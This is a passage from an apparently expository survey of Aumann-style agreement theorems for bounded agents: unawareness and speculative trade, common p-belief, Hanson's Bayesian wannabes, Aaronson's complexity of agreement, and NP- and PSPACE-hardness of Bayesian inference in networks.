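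To allow this, Galanis drops the axiom "Projections Preserve Knowledge" from the earlier model of Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper. Under this axiom, roughly, leaving some questions out of a description doesn't change what an agent knows about the rest. Watson's "no intruder" state corresponds to two of Holmes's states, one in which the dog barked and one in which it didn't. Holmes knows in only one of them that there was no intruder, so the axiom would require Watson's single state to describe Holmes as both knowing and not knowing it.

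Aumann's theorem still holds for posteriors described in terms that both agents are commonly known to be aware of. In those terms, Holmes and Watson both have a posterior of 1/2, and this is common knowledge. But Holmes's actual posterior is 1, so he would gladly bet on "no intruder" at even odds, and Watson sees no reason to refuse. Economists' no-trade theorems normally rule out speculative bets between people with a common prior, because such people could not agree to disagree about the bet's value.

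The standard protocol wouldn't help Watson. If Holmes announced a probability of 1, Watson would have to keep only the states in which Holmes would say that, but Watson can't describe any such state.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved a generalised agreement theorem in 2013, and Meier and Schipper's *Speculative Trade under Unawareness* (2014) extends it from finite to infinite sets of states. Two agents with a common prior cannot have common certainty that both strictly prefer to trade. But both can strictly prefer to trade while having common certainty only that both are willing to, which is impossible in the standard model. Any transaction cost, however small, rules out such speculation.

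The contrast with Galanis's example depends on whether the actual expected gains are common knowledge, not on the projection axiom alone. *Speculation Under Unawareness* (Galanis 2018) shows that, even without the probabilistic version of that axiom, a common prior rules out common knowledge of a bet that both sides expect to gain from. Holmes and Watson can bet because Holmes's expected gain is not common knowledge, and dropping the axiom lets Watson be wrong about it.

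Without common knowledge, unaware agents can even have a bet that looks good to both of them in every state. Galanis's example has three equally likely states, and Bob has no information about which is true. He gains 1 in states 1 and 3 and loses 1.5 in state 2, so his expected gain is 1/6. Alice takes the other side. As in the alarm example, she considers {1, 2} possible in state 1, {2} in state 2 and {2, 3} in state 3, but here the reason is that her awareness differs between states. She expects to gain 1/4 in states 1 and 3 and 1.5 in state 2.

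In the standard model, both agents know any fact that holds in every state, but here a less aware agent may not be able to work it out. Galanis proves that no such bet exists if each agent's beliefs take account of what her level of awareness reveals. Alice's beliefs don't. Her awareness is different in each of the three states, so if she took account of it, she would know which one is true.

These models mostly assume that agents don't suspect they are missing anything. According to Meier and Schipper, Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that people should learn from past surprises that they may be unaware of something, and so should be wary of speculative trades. Watson, for example, might wonder why Holmes is so keen to bet. Like Fagin and Halpern's awareness model, these models also describe an agent who lacks a concept better than one who can't finish a calculation.

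### Belief without its consequences

Matsuhisa and Usami allow an agent to believe something without believing everything that follows from it. Their agents needn't believe tautologies either. But an agent who believes a statement must also believe every logically equivalent statement, so each agent believes either all tautologies or none.

Matsuhisa and Usami define posteriors for such agents using evident beliefs, which are events that an agent believes whenever they occur. An agent's evidence at a state is the intersection of all her evident beliefs that are true there. Her posterior for an event is the probability, under the common prior conditioned on this evidence, that the event occurs and she is aware of it. Matsuhisa and Usami prove that, in a finite model, if all agents are aware of an event whenever it occurs and their posteriors for it are common belief, then those posteriors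 are equal.

The theorem relies heavily on its definition of evidence. The agent's evidence always contains the true state. At any other state in it, all the same evident beliefs are true, and possibly more, so her evidence there is the same or narrower. Evidence therefore satisfies truth and positive introspection, however incomplete her other beliefs are. Her posteriors come from conditioning exactly on this evidence, so the theorem relaxes logical omniscience about beliefs but still assumes that she can do the probability calculation.

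### Nearly common knowledge

Common knowledge may be impossible to achieve. *Uncommon Knowledge* discusses the standard example of two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp. Whoever sends the last message cannot be sure it arrived, so on the usual analysis the generals never achieve common knowledge and never attack. The dissertation calls it absurd that they would still not attack after, say, seventeen messages.

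In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced common p-belief, which replaces the knowledge in common knowledge with a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. Suppose the messenger gets through 99% of the time and nobody expects a reply. If he arrives, the second general is certain of it, and the first gives it probability 0.99. The message's arrival is then common 0.99-belief after a single trip.

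Monderer and Samet showed that if two agents share a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Zvika Neeman later reduced the bound to 1 − p. To see why, let a and b be Alice's and Bob's posteriors for an event A. If these posteriors are common p-belief, there is an event E such that whenever E occurs, Alice and Bob have these posteriors and each assigns E a probability of at least p. Let x be the probability of A given E.

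Now combine all of Alice's cells that overlap E. Her posterior is a in every one of them, so A has probability a in the combined set, and at least a share p of that set's probability lies in E. The rest could fall entirely outside A or entirely inside it, so

p · x ≤ a ≤ p · x + (1 − p).

Bob's posterior b has the same limits, so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. If p is 0.95, that is five percentage points.

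A three-state example shows that this bound can't be improved. Let state 1 be nine times as likely as each of states 2 and 3. Alice can't tell state 1 from state 2, and Bob can't tell state 1 from state 3. If the true state is 1, both give it a probability of 0.9. For the event {2}, Alice's posterior is 0.1 and Bob's is 0. Those posteriors are common 0.9-belief, and they differ by exactly 0.1.

In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) measure closeness to common knowledge with two numbers. An event A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B if each agent can recognise some event whose mismatch with B has at most δ times B's probability, and at most a share ε of B lies outside A. In the three-state example, let B be {1}. Alice can recognise {1, 2}, and the mismatch, state 2, is one ninth as likely as state 1. Bob can recognise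 {1, 3}, and state 3 is also one ninth as likely as state 1. Both agents have the stated posteriors throughout B, so the posteriors are (1/9, 0)-common knowledge on B.

Setting both numbers to zero gives ordinary common knowledge. Pawlowitsch and colleagues prove that their definition is equivalent to an infinite hierarchy of approximate knowledge with the same δ and ε at every level. Their agreement theorem assumes only approximate common knowledge that each posterior lies in some interval, and bounds the difference between the posteriors in terms of δ, ε and the widths of the intervals. It holds for general probability spaces, including continuous ones. Earlier results of this kind for weakened versions of common p-belief covered only countable spaces. They also extend their approach to repeated exchanges, including ones in which noise distorts the agents' messages.

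These bounds allow Alice and Bob some doubt about each other's reasoning. If the model includes states in which Alice misses an inference, Bob can give those states a small probability instead of ruling them out, and the two agents' posteriors can still end up close. But p measures how sure they are of each other, and each agent must still calculate their own posterior exactly.

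## What are two agents disagreeing about when they differ only in calculation?

The agents in Hanson's model, whom he calls Bayesian wannabes, don't have to calculate their posteriors exactly. Each tries to match the estimates of a perfect Bayesian with the same prior and evidence. Two wannabes can disagree because they have different priors, have seen different evidence, or have made different errors in calculation.

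Hanson (1998), in the dissertation *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, assumes a common prior and asks what could sustain a disagreement that both people know about. Aumann's theorem rules out differences in information alone, but errors can apparently sustain one. Two people might value a gold coin and agree on everything except π, which one takes to be 3.14 and the other 22/7. If the coin is worth 1,000π dollars, one says $3,140 and the other about $3,143. Each knows which figure the other uses, and neither is willing to calculate π more exactly. The case is harder when Alice and Bob have different evidence and also make errors.

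### Errors and average errors

Let X be the quantity that Alice and Bob are estimating. If X is 1 when some event happens and 0 when it doesn't, estimating X means giving the event a probability. A perfect Bayesian with Alice's evidence would estimate X by averaging it over her cell, using the prior as weights. Call the result X_A(ω), where ω is the true state. Alice's actual estimate is

X_A(ω) + e_A(ω),

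where e_A(ω) is her error. A perfect Bayesian always has an error of 0 in this sense, even when her evidence misleads her about X. Hanson puts almost no restrictions on the errors. They can vary from state to state, and Alice's estimates of a, b and a + b need not add up. But every state is a self-consistent description of the world, so the model has no impossible worlds.

Alice's average error over a set of states is the average of e_A(ω) across the set, again weighted by the prior. To adapt another of Hanson's examples, suppose a jar holds 1,000 jelly beans, plus 100 more if a first coin landed heads and another 100 if a second coin did. Alice saw the first coin and Bob saw the second. Both have the same photographs of the jar, taken before anyone added the extra beans, and a perfect reasoner could work out from them that it held 1,000. Alice's method of counting gives 1,120, and Bob's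 gives 970. Each then adds 100 if the coin they saw landed heads, and 50 for the coin they didn't see.

| First coin | Second coin | Beans | Alice's estimate | Bob's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1,200 | 1,270 | 1,120 | 150 |
| Heads | Tails | 1,100 | 1,270 | 1,020 | 250 |
| Tails | Heads | 1,100 | 1,170 | 1,120 | 50 |
| Tails | Tails | 1,000 | 1,170 | 1,020 | 150 |
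| Average | | 1,100 | 1,220 | 1,070 | 150 |

Alice's error is +120 in every state and Bob's is −30. If they know each other's methods, it is common knowledge that her estimate is at least 50 higher than his. The gap varies only because of the coins, so if Alice and Bob told each other what they saw, it would be 150 in every state.

### The theorem

Hanson's theorem is that if two wannabes agree to disagree about X, and agree that their estimates meet some easily computed conditions, they must also agree to disagree about an average error. The proof is short when everything is common knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate exceeds Bob's by at least ε, and let M again be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. As in Aumann's proof, the perfect estimates for Alice's evidence average out across M to the average of X, and so do those for Bob's. Any difference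 between the averages of their actual estimates must come from their errors:

Alice's average error − Bob's average error = average gap between their estimates ≥ ε.

In the jar example, 120 − (−30) = 150. The coins don't change this result, because the states in which they raise Alice's estimate relative to Bob's balance those in which they lower it.

We now need two conditions on what the agents believe about their errors. The first, which Hanson calls self-respect, is that an agent estimates her own average error to be zero or close to it. If Alice's errors average m over a set of states, subtracting m from her estimate in all of them reduces her expected squared error by m², so if she thought she was overcounting by 120, she would already have subtracted 120. She doesn't need to correct each state separately, which could take as much computation as a perfect Bayesian uses.

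The second condition is that the agents are savvy, meaning that their estimates respect the inequality above. If Bob is savvy and thinks his own average error is zero, he must think Alice's is at least ε. Alice thinks hers is zero, so they disagree about it by at least ε. If they agree that they meet the conditions and both understand this argument, they agree to disagree about her average error.

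In the jar example, Alice and Bob can both work out the average gap of 150 between their estimates without knowing how many beans there are. Bob wrongly concludes that Alice overcounts by 150, and Alice wrongly concludes that Bob undercounts by 150.

### Why private information is irrelevant

Alice's average error is taken over all the states in M, so it is the same whichever one is true. If she sees heads instead of tails, her estimate of the number of beans rises from 1,170 to 1,270, but her average error is still 120. The states also describe how each agent reasons, so an agent's private knowledge of its own thinking doesn't change the average either. Hanson therefore classes a disagreement about average error as purely about computation.

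This makes private information irrelevant for a perfect Bayesian, but a wannabe may still learn from it. For example, whether a given number is prime is also the same in every self-consistent state, yet Bob can learn something about it from Alice's test result. Hanson (1997) announced a draft of the theorem in a mailing-list post headed *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, and concluded in the abstract that disagreements "must be fundamentally about computation". In the abstract of the 2003 version, he says only that the result suggests disagreements are not fundamentally due to different information about the world. That version also gives a stronger result, in which the agents agree that one agent's estimate of the average error is the same in every state.

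If Bob's estimate would be the same in every state, Alice can't learn anything from it about which coin he saw or how a randomised test came out. But he may have done a long calculation that she hasn't, and she could still learn from the answer. If the calculation has no random steps, its answer is the same in every self-consistent state. It would count as private information only if we added impossible worlds to the model. Whether a difference between the two agents counts as information or calculation therefore depends partly on which worlds the modeller admits.

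### When agreement is only approximate

Hanson's full theorem doesn't need common knowledge. A condition like common p-belief in the disagreement is enough. Let p now stand for the accuracy of the agents' confidence that they are in the agreed disagreement: among the states in which an agent has it, she is right in at least a share p, weighted by the prior. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest possible values of X. Suppose Bob believes that both agents' accuracy is at least p, each agent puts their own average error within δ of zero, and Bob's estimates satisfy the savvy condition exactly. The disagreement about Alice's average error is then at least

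pε − 2(1 − p)R − δ/p − δ.

The second term allows for states in which an agent wrongly thinks they are in the agreed disagreement. In those states, their estimates could be wrong by as much as R.

Hanson illustrates this with three states. The event occurs in states 1 and 2, and the true state is 2, which has about 94% of the prior probability. Alice can't tell state 1 from state 2, and Bob can't tell state 2 from state 3. Perfect Bayesians with their information would give the event probabilities of 1 and 0.97. Hanson gives Alice an error of −0.01 and Bob an error of −0.15, so they announce 0.99 and 0.82. With ε = 0.15, p = 0.95 and δ = 0, they must disagree about Alice's average error by at least 0.0425. Bob thinks her average error is 0.09 when it is −0.01, and that his own is zero when it is −0.15. So an agent can meet every condition of the theorem and still be badly wrong about who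 is biased.

The guarantee disappears quickly as the assumptions weaken. In this example, the bound is zero or negative if p is below about 93%. If p stays at 95% but each agent allows that their own average error could be 0.02, the guaranteed disagreement falls from 0.0425 to about 0.0015. For a gap of one percentage point between two probabilities, p would have to be above 99.5% even with δ = 0. The theorem therefore applies best to large disagreements that both sides clearly recognise.

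### Is the average error any easier to settle?

Hanson admits that the average error would be extremely difficult to compute exactly, because this requires Alice's actual estimate and the perfect one in every state of M, most of which never happen. With a purely mathematical question, the theorem hardly changes the problem. The error in taking π to be 22/7 is 22/7 − π in every state, and anyone who could compute it exactly would know π. The theorem is more useful with the jar, because it separates the counting methods from the coins. Alice and Bob could try their methods on a jar whose contents they know, although this would help only if they make similar errors on both jars.

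Even so, they may be unable to find out whose method is biased, and in that case it is arguably reasonable for them to keep disagreeing. Hanson says it isn't clear whether disagreements purely about computation are rational. He suspects that both agents could gain if they adopted an intermediate estimate and one paid the other, but he leaves open whether this idea can be made precise and whether such a deal could be enforced.

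A simpler reply is that each agent should move towards the other, and that refusing is irrational if it makes their estimates less accurate on average. But the agents also disagree about what would make them more accurate, and each expects compromise to make its own estimates worse. Alice thinks her average error is zero and Bob's is −150, so moving to the midpoint would give her an average error of −75. Bob thinks moving there would give him an average error of +75.

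They do agree that their average errors differ by 150, so both know that at least one of them has an average error of at least 75 in size. If Alice has no particular reason to think it is Bob, she has little basis for putting her own average error at zero. This undermines the self-respect condition that the theorem relies on, though it doesn't tell her what the right estimate is.

### Averaging over mental contexts

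Cowen and Hanson offer a reason to compromise that doesn't require knowing who is biased. A person's beliefs depend partly on her mental context, which includes her style of analysis, the assumptions she has chosen and what she has been thinking about recently. If she doesn't know which context is most reliable, she should prefer an average of the estimates that many contexts would produce to the estimate from her current one. She can do some of this averaging alone by approaching the problem again in a different way. Bob's opinion gives her an estimate from another context, so it is useful to her even if he has no evidence beyond hers.

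The arithmetic supports this up to a point. The squared error of a midpoint is never larger than the average of the two squared errors. With the jar, the midpoint has an error of +45 in every state, for a squared error of 2,025, while choosing one of the two estimates at random gives an average squared error of (120² + 30²)/2 = 7,650. But Bob's error is −30, so he would do better by ignoring Alice. Averaging also can't remove an error that both methods share. If Bob overcounted by 30 instead of undercounting, the midpoint would be 75 too high.

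*A Model Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, works out how much weight wannabes should give each other. Two agents take turns estimating the sum of a series of independent clues, and each sees a new clue before speaking. A perfect Bayesian would add her new clue to the other agent's last report and give no weight to her own previous report, because the other agent has already used it. The wannabes add random errors to the ideal estimate, know how large these errors tend to be, and correct for them. They remember only their latest clue and the last two reports.

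When the clues and the errors have equal variance, each agent eventually gives a weight of 0.57 to the other's last report and 0.39 to their own. An agent's own earlier report now has some value because it doesn't contain the other agent's latest error. If Bob's errors have four times the variance of Alice's, she gives 0.67 to her own report and 0.32 to his, while he gives 0.17 to his own and 0.51 to hers.

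These weights depend on everyone agreeing how error-prone each agent is. The errors in the model also average to zero, so neither agent has the kind of bias that Hanson's theorem is about. Cowen and Hanson would treat reliability as another topic to pool evidence on. In their example, two witnesses who saw the same car drive off don't know which of them has better eyesight, but they can compare who wears glasses. Alice and Bob may have no similar evidence about their counting methods. Each may also start out believing that they reason better than other people, which Cowen and Hanson think is typical of human disagreements. Alice and Bob would then not have a common prior.

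## Can agents with limited computing power hold the conversation that leads to agreement?

Hanson's theorem identifies something else that disagreeing wannabes must disagree about, but it doesn't give them a way to reach agreement. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson looks for one. He considers separately how many messages Alice and Bob exchange and how much computation each message requires. He first studies the number of messages, assuming that both agents are perfect Bayesians with a common prior.

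If Alice and Bob each hold n bits of information about X, a quantity between 0 and 1, they may have to exchange all 2n bits before their estimates of X are exactly equal. Aaronson therefore requires only (ε, δ)-agreement, which means that their estimates are within ε of each other, except with probability at most δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the estimates must be within 0.1 of each other with probability at least 90%. The probability comes from the common prior, so it describes what the agents should expect before either has observed anything.

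Aaronson proves that the standard protocol produces (ε, δ)-agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is at most 1,000 messages, however many facts the agents know.

### Why an estimate has no expected direction

The proof uses the fact that a perfect Bayesian's expected future estimate equals her present one. This holds because new information splits her cell into smaller cells, and her estimate over the whole cell is the weighted average of her estimates over the parts. Suppose that in the nine-state example Alice is in the cell {4, 5, 6} and gives the event {3, 4} a probability of 1/3. She will learn from Bob's announcement whether the state is 4. Her estimate will rise to 1 with probability 1/3 and fall to 0 with probability 2/3, so on average it will still be 1/3. Her estimates therefore follow a random walk with no drift.

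A similar property links one agent's announcement to the other's expected reply. Suppose an onlooker shares the prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. When Alice announces 90%, his estimate also becomes 90%, because X averages 90% over each of the cells in which she would have said so. Bob's next estimate will combine her announcement with his own evidence, so the onlooker expects it to average 90%, even if Bob has just said 5%. In Aaronson's example, they are discussing whether useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and most people would expect Bob to go up to 10% or 15% at most, out of deference to a friend.

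Aaronson states a stronger property, that Alice expects Bob's reply to equal her own number on average. This can fail because she may know more than others can infer from her number. In the nine-state example, if she is in {1, 2, 3}, she announces 1/3 knowing that Bob will answer 1/2. The onlooker can rule out only states 7, 8 and 9. He expects Bob to answer 1/2 in four of the six remaining states and 0 in the other two, which averages 1/3. The bound on messages requires only that the onlooker's expectation match Alice's number.

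### Counting the messages

Let a be Alice's latest announcement and b Bob's estimate after hearing it. Whatever a is, b equals a plus a change that averages zero, so

average of b² = average of a² + average of (b − a)²,

where each average is over the whole prior. Until Alice and Bob reach (ε, δ)-agreement, a and b differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ, and the last term is more than δε². The same holds when Bob speaks and Alice updates. Each message therefore raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². Since the estimates lie between 0 and 1, this average can't exceed 1, and the agents must reach (ε, δ)-agreement within 1/(δε²) messages.

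In the nine-state example, the average square of Alice's first estimate is 2/27. It rises to 3/27 for Bob's estimate after he hears hers, and to 4/27 for Alice's next estimate. It then stops rising because the two agents agree in every state.

We can tighten the bound. If X averages μ under the prior, the average squared estimate starts at μ² or more and can't rise above μ. The difference between μ and μ² is at most 1/4, so 250 messages are enough when ε = δ = 0.1.

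The bound doesn't depend on n because the agents only have to agree with each other. Suppose X is an entry in a huge table of random numbers between 0 and 1. Alice knows its row and Bob knows its column. Each starts by estimating X as the average of that row or column, which is close to 1/2, so they nearly agree before either speaks. To find X to within 0.1, they would typically have to exchange a number of bits proportional to n.

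(ε, δ)-agreement also allows the agents to fail in states that are rare under their shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, those states could be common. Aaronson conjectures that for some problems the agents would need to exchange on the order of n bits to come within ε in every state. The theorem also guarantees only that the agents come close at some point in the conversation, and they may be far apart again after the next message.

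### Two-bit messages and a slow conversation

An exact probability can take many digits to write down, so a conversation with few messages might still require many bits. Aaronson rules this out with a version in which each message takes two bits. Both agents can calculate the estimate of an onlooker who knows only the prior and the messages. Each agent says "high" if their own estimate is more than ε/4 above the onlooker's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

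If Alice and Bob differ by more than ε, at least one of them differs from the onlooker by more than ε/2. When that agent says "high" or "low", the onlooker's estimate moves by more than ε/4, and the average square of that estimate rises. If the other agent speaks first, that message may close the gap before the distant agent can report it. But to close the gap, Bob's estimate or the onlooker's must move substantially, which also raises an average square. The agents need at most 3,072/(δε²) messages, or about three million for ε = δ = 0.1. Aaronson didn't try to make the constant small.

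He also constructs a problem on which the standard protocol is almost as slow as the bound allows. Alice holds random values x₁, …, xₙ, each equal to 1 or −1, and Bob holds y₁, …, yₙ of the same kind. They want to estimate

X = 1/2 + 2ε(x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. Alice knows x₁, so apart from small effects of the cut-off her first estimate is 1/2 + 2εx₁, while Bob's is 1/2. Her announcement reveals x₁ to him. He can now work out the term x₁y₁, which moves his estimate 2ε away from hers. His reply reveals y₁ and lets her work out y₁x₂, which moves her estimate 2ε away from his. Every message settles one disagreement and creates another, until they run out of values.

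This conversation takes on the order of 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) messages, with much smaller constants than in the upper bound. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/2, it takes about 1,900 messages, while the upper bound is two million. For agreement protocols in general, Aaronson could only prove a lower bound on the order of log(1/ε) bits, and he left open whether any problem needs many more bits whatever protocol the agents use.

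Aaronson's attenuated protocol is meant to improve on the slow example by making messages gradually less informative. Alice sends her first k values in a single message, but replaces the i-th value with a coin flip with probability i/k, so her first values are fairly reliable and the k-th is pure noise. Bob sends a message of the same kind. Stopping a normal conversation leaves one full-size disagreement, but he argues that adding noise gradually leaves many small ones, which tend to cancel, and that two messages of about log(1/δ) bits each are enough.

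Aaronson's calculation seems to contain a mistake. It treats Alice's estimate of yᵢ as a scaled-down copy of yᵢ, but she can only scale down the value she received, and the coin flip may have reversed its sign. She and Bob can then count the term xᵢyᵢ with opposite signs. For δ = 1/2, his formula gives k ≈ 11. If we ignore the cut-off, the root-mean-square gap between the agents after both messages is about 4.9ε, up from 2ε before anyone spoke. The example still shows that the standard protocol can be slow, but it doesn't show that attenuation is faster.

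### More than two agents

Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki had already proved that any number of agents with a common prior will eventually agree if they pass their estimates around a network in which information can get from every agent to every other. Aaronson bounds the number of messages this takes. Let N be the number of agents and d the network's diameter, the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one agent to another. If the agents repeatedly send their estimates outward from one central agent and back, every pair reaches (ε, δ)-agreement after on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages.

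The factor d² appears because progress depends on the square of the gap between neighbours, and two distant agents can differ by ε while neighbours on the path between them differ by only about ε/d. The factor N appears because reaching everyone takes on the order of N messages. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to several tasks as well as several agents.

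### Imitating a perfect Bayesian

These protocols require agents to announce estimates that they may be unable to compute. Before asking whether bounded agents can still agree, we need to define success, because agreement alone is not enough. Two agents who ignore all their evidence and both answer 1/3 agree immediately, but they could just as well have answered 2/3.

In Aaronson's test, a referee with unlimited computing power sees the true state and a transcript of the conversation, then guesses whether the agents were perfect Bayesians or bounded agents imitating them. The imitation succeeds if, however the referee decides, the probability of guessing "perfect Bayesians" differs between the two cases by at most a tiny number ζ, such as 0.00001. Aaronson regards passing this test as sufficient for honest agreement, though perhaps not necessary. Conversation calibration is a weaker requirement.

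The standard protocol requires Bob to be sure that Alice has drawn every inference a perfect Bayesian would. Passing the test would solve this problem. If even the referee can hardly tell Alice from a perfect Bayesian, Bob can't either, so his beliefs about her computing power barely affect what he says.

Aaronson assumes that the agents can do two things:

- evaluate X in any given state;
- draw a random state from any cell of either agent's original partition, with the probabilities that the prior gives.

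Both subroutines can be approximate. Aumann's framework already assumes that Alice knows Bob's partition, so letting her sample from his cells is less odd than it may seem. Aaronson compares this sampling to imagining what someone else might be thinking.

The assumption that agents can evaluate X in any state is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose X is whether a particular 200-digit number is prime. If the states are all logically possible, evaluating X in any of them means answering the original question. If the states include impossible worlds, each state specifies an answer, so evaluation is easy, but the agents then need a way to sample from a prior over those worlds. Aaronson's result therefore helps agents who face too many states, but not agents who can't finish the calculation within a single state.

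### Adding noise to the messages

Alice can estimate X by sampling states from her cell and averaging, but a small error can change her message. In the two-bit protocol, suppose her exact estimate is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ above the boundary between "medium" and "high". She would need around 2²⁰⁰ samples to tell which side it is on. If she sends the wrong message, Bob will rule out states that he should have kept, possibly including the true one. Aaronson calls this the knife-edge problem.

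His solution is for all agents, including perfect Bayesians, to add random noise to their estimates before announcing them. The noise is at most ε/40 in either direction, and smaller amounts are more likely. Two nearly equal estimates then produce nearly the same distribution of messages, so a small sampling error is hard to detect. Bob also weights each state by how close Alice's estimate would have been, in that state, to the number she announced, instead of treating all states that fit the message equally. A small error in his model of her reasoning then changes the weights only slightly.

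Perfect Bayesians who use this smoothed protocol still reach (ε, δ)-agreement after at most 2/(δε²) messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 2,000 messages.

Alice imitates them by preparing a tree of samples before the conversation starts. She draws K states from her own cell. For each of these, she draws K states from the cell Bob would have in that state, then for each of those, K states from the cell she would have, and so on, with one level for each of the R messages. When Bob announces a number, she uses the lower levels to estimate what he would have announced in each sampled state, and reweights the states accordingly. The levels correspond to the layers of reasoning in the nine-state example.

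### What the imitation costs

The tree contains about Kᴿ states, and K must itself be enormous. If a message had only a one-in-a-million chance from Alice's point of view, she needs about a million samples to find one state that explains it, and she has to explain a long series of messages. Aaronson puts the number of subroutine calls on the order of

exp( 8 ln(550/ε)/(δ³ε⁶) + 4 ln(1/ζ)/(δε²) ).

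The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, so how much the agents know affects the total computing time only through the time each call takes. For ε = δ = 0.1, however, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is 10⁹, and the factor in front raises the exponent to about 7 × 10¹⁰, so the number of calls would have some 30 billion digits. Even for ε = δ = 1/2, which requires at most 16 messages, Aaronson gives a figure of more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴. Aaronson's version of the paper for economists has the same constants.

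An agent who could look up the prior probability of every state could add them up. With ε = δ = 0.1, this would take less computation than the imitation unless describing a state took roughly a hundred billion bits, or 12 gigabytes. The theorem shows that the computation need not grow exponentially with the agents' knowledge, but it doesn't give them a usable method.

Aaronson replies that the first algorithm to avoid exponential growth is often hopelessly slow, and that later ones are often practical. He also conjectures that the 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent could be reduced to 1/(δ²ε⁴) or even 1/(δε²). Even the smaller of these is 1,000 when ε = δ = 0.1, and e¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is still far too many, so a practical method would need a bigger improvement. He lists as an open question whether the number of steps can be made polynomial in 1/δ and 1/ε.

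His other point seems more promising. The agents need so much computation because they can sample only from their original cells. They have to draw a vast number of states and keep the few that fit what they have heard. Real agents can probably find some of these states directly, by imagining situations that would explain the other person's remarks. If Alice could sample from the states that fit the conversation so far, she might need far fewer samples.

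### Exact posteriors in limited time

*Posteriors in Limited Time* (2022) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about agreement. A state in its model lists the values of many variables, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. An agent has limited time if she can do only a polynomial number of arithmetic steps. The main theorem is that such an agent can compute an exact posterior only if the prior is factorisable, meaning that the variables divide into mutually independent blocks. She can then ignore every block irrelevant to her question.

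For example, a prior that gives probability 1/4 to each of the four results of two coin tosses is factorisable. Suppose instead that it gives 1/6 to two heads, 1/2 to heads then tails, 1/4 to tails then heads and 1/12 to two tails. The first coin then lands heads with probability 2/3 and the second with 5/12. If the tosses were independent, two heads would have probability 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18. The prior gives two heads 1/6, so the tosses aren't independent and the prior isn't factorisable.

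This doesn't contradict Aaronson, because his agents never need an exact posterior, and *Posteriors in Limited Time* explicitly sets approximation aside. But even for exact posteriors, the condition seems too strong. Suppose a hundred coins lie in a row, the first is fair, and each later coin matches the one before it with probability 0.9. No block of coins is independent of the others, so the prior isn't factorisable. Yet if we learn that the first coin is heads, we can calculate the exact probability of heads for each later coin in turn, reaching the hundredth in 99 short steps. The theorem's proof doesn't account for shortcuts like this because it assumes that the agent adds up the combinations one by one.

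The paper then argues that agents must check whether the prior is factorisable, and that they can do this only if they can tell every state from every other. Agreement would then be trivial, since both agents would know everything. But in Aumann's framework an agent knows the whole prior, however coarse her partition is. Her partition limits what she knows about the true state, and whether the prior is factorisable doesn't depend on the true state. The argument works better for agents who have to learn the prior from data they can only partly observe, but such agents may not have a common prior.

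### Networks in which the inference is hard

The hardness results for networks are a more serious challenge because they also apply to approximate posteriors. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies agents who each receive a private signal about a hidden state of the world. They all announce their posteriors in every round, but each agent hears only her neighbours. Hazła and colleagues prove that computing an agent's posterior can be NP-hard by the third round, when she has heard her neighbours twice. An efficient method that worked in every case could therefore be used to solve every NP-complete problem efficiently.

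Their proof encodes the exact cover problem in the network. The problem starts with a list of items and a list of sets, with three items in each set and each item in three sets. An exact cover is a selection of sets that contains every item exactly once, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The network has one agent for each set and one for each item. Each set agent has a private signal, which is positive or negative. Each item agent hears the three agents whose sets contain that item, as well as an agent called Dave, who has his own signal. Carol hears the item agents but not the set agents or Dave.

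Hazła and colleagues choose the probabilities so that Carol's observations have only two possible explanations. Either all the set agents had positive signals and Dave had a negative one, or Dave had a positive signal and the sets with positive signals form an exact cover. The two explanations point to opposite conclusions about the hidden state, and the second is overwhelmingly more likely if an exact cover exists. Carol should therefore be almost certain of one conclusion if there is an exact cover and almost certain of the opposite if there isn't, so even a rough estimate of her posterior would reveal whether there is one.

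They prove a similar result for agents who announce only which of two states they think more likely. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2018) strengthens this result by showing that computing the posterior in such a conversation is PSPACE-hard, and so is approximating it in any meaningful way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but no limit on time, and computer scientists generally expect its hardest problems to be harder than NP-complete ones.

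The computation is much easier in some networks. Hazła and colleagues describe a general method in which an agent lists every combination of private signals, works out what everyone would have announced under each, and strikes out the combinations that don't fit what it heard. With two possible signals per agent, the bound on the method's running time includes a factor of 2²ⁿ⁻¹ for n agents, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ for 30 agents. The method becomes efficient if the number of agents who can influence any one agent, directly or indirectly, stays below a fixed limit. A modified version is efficient if every agent directly hears everyone who influences her indirectly. Carol's computation is hard because she has to reconstruct what the item agents heard from people she can't hear.

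These results are compatible with Aaronson's because they measure difficulty differently. Hazła and colleagues study how the amount of computation grows with the number of agents, while Aaronson's simulation is for two agents, who may have an enormous number of possible observations. The hardness results also concern the worst case. The signals that create Carol's puzzle arise with exponentially small probability, and Hazła and colleagues leave open whether the problem is hard in more common cases. Aaronson's agents can do badly in such rare cases and still pass the referee's test, because the test averages over the prior. His bound also allows an amount of computation that is exponential in the number of messages.

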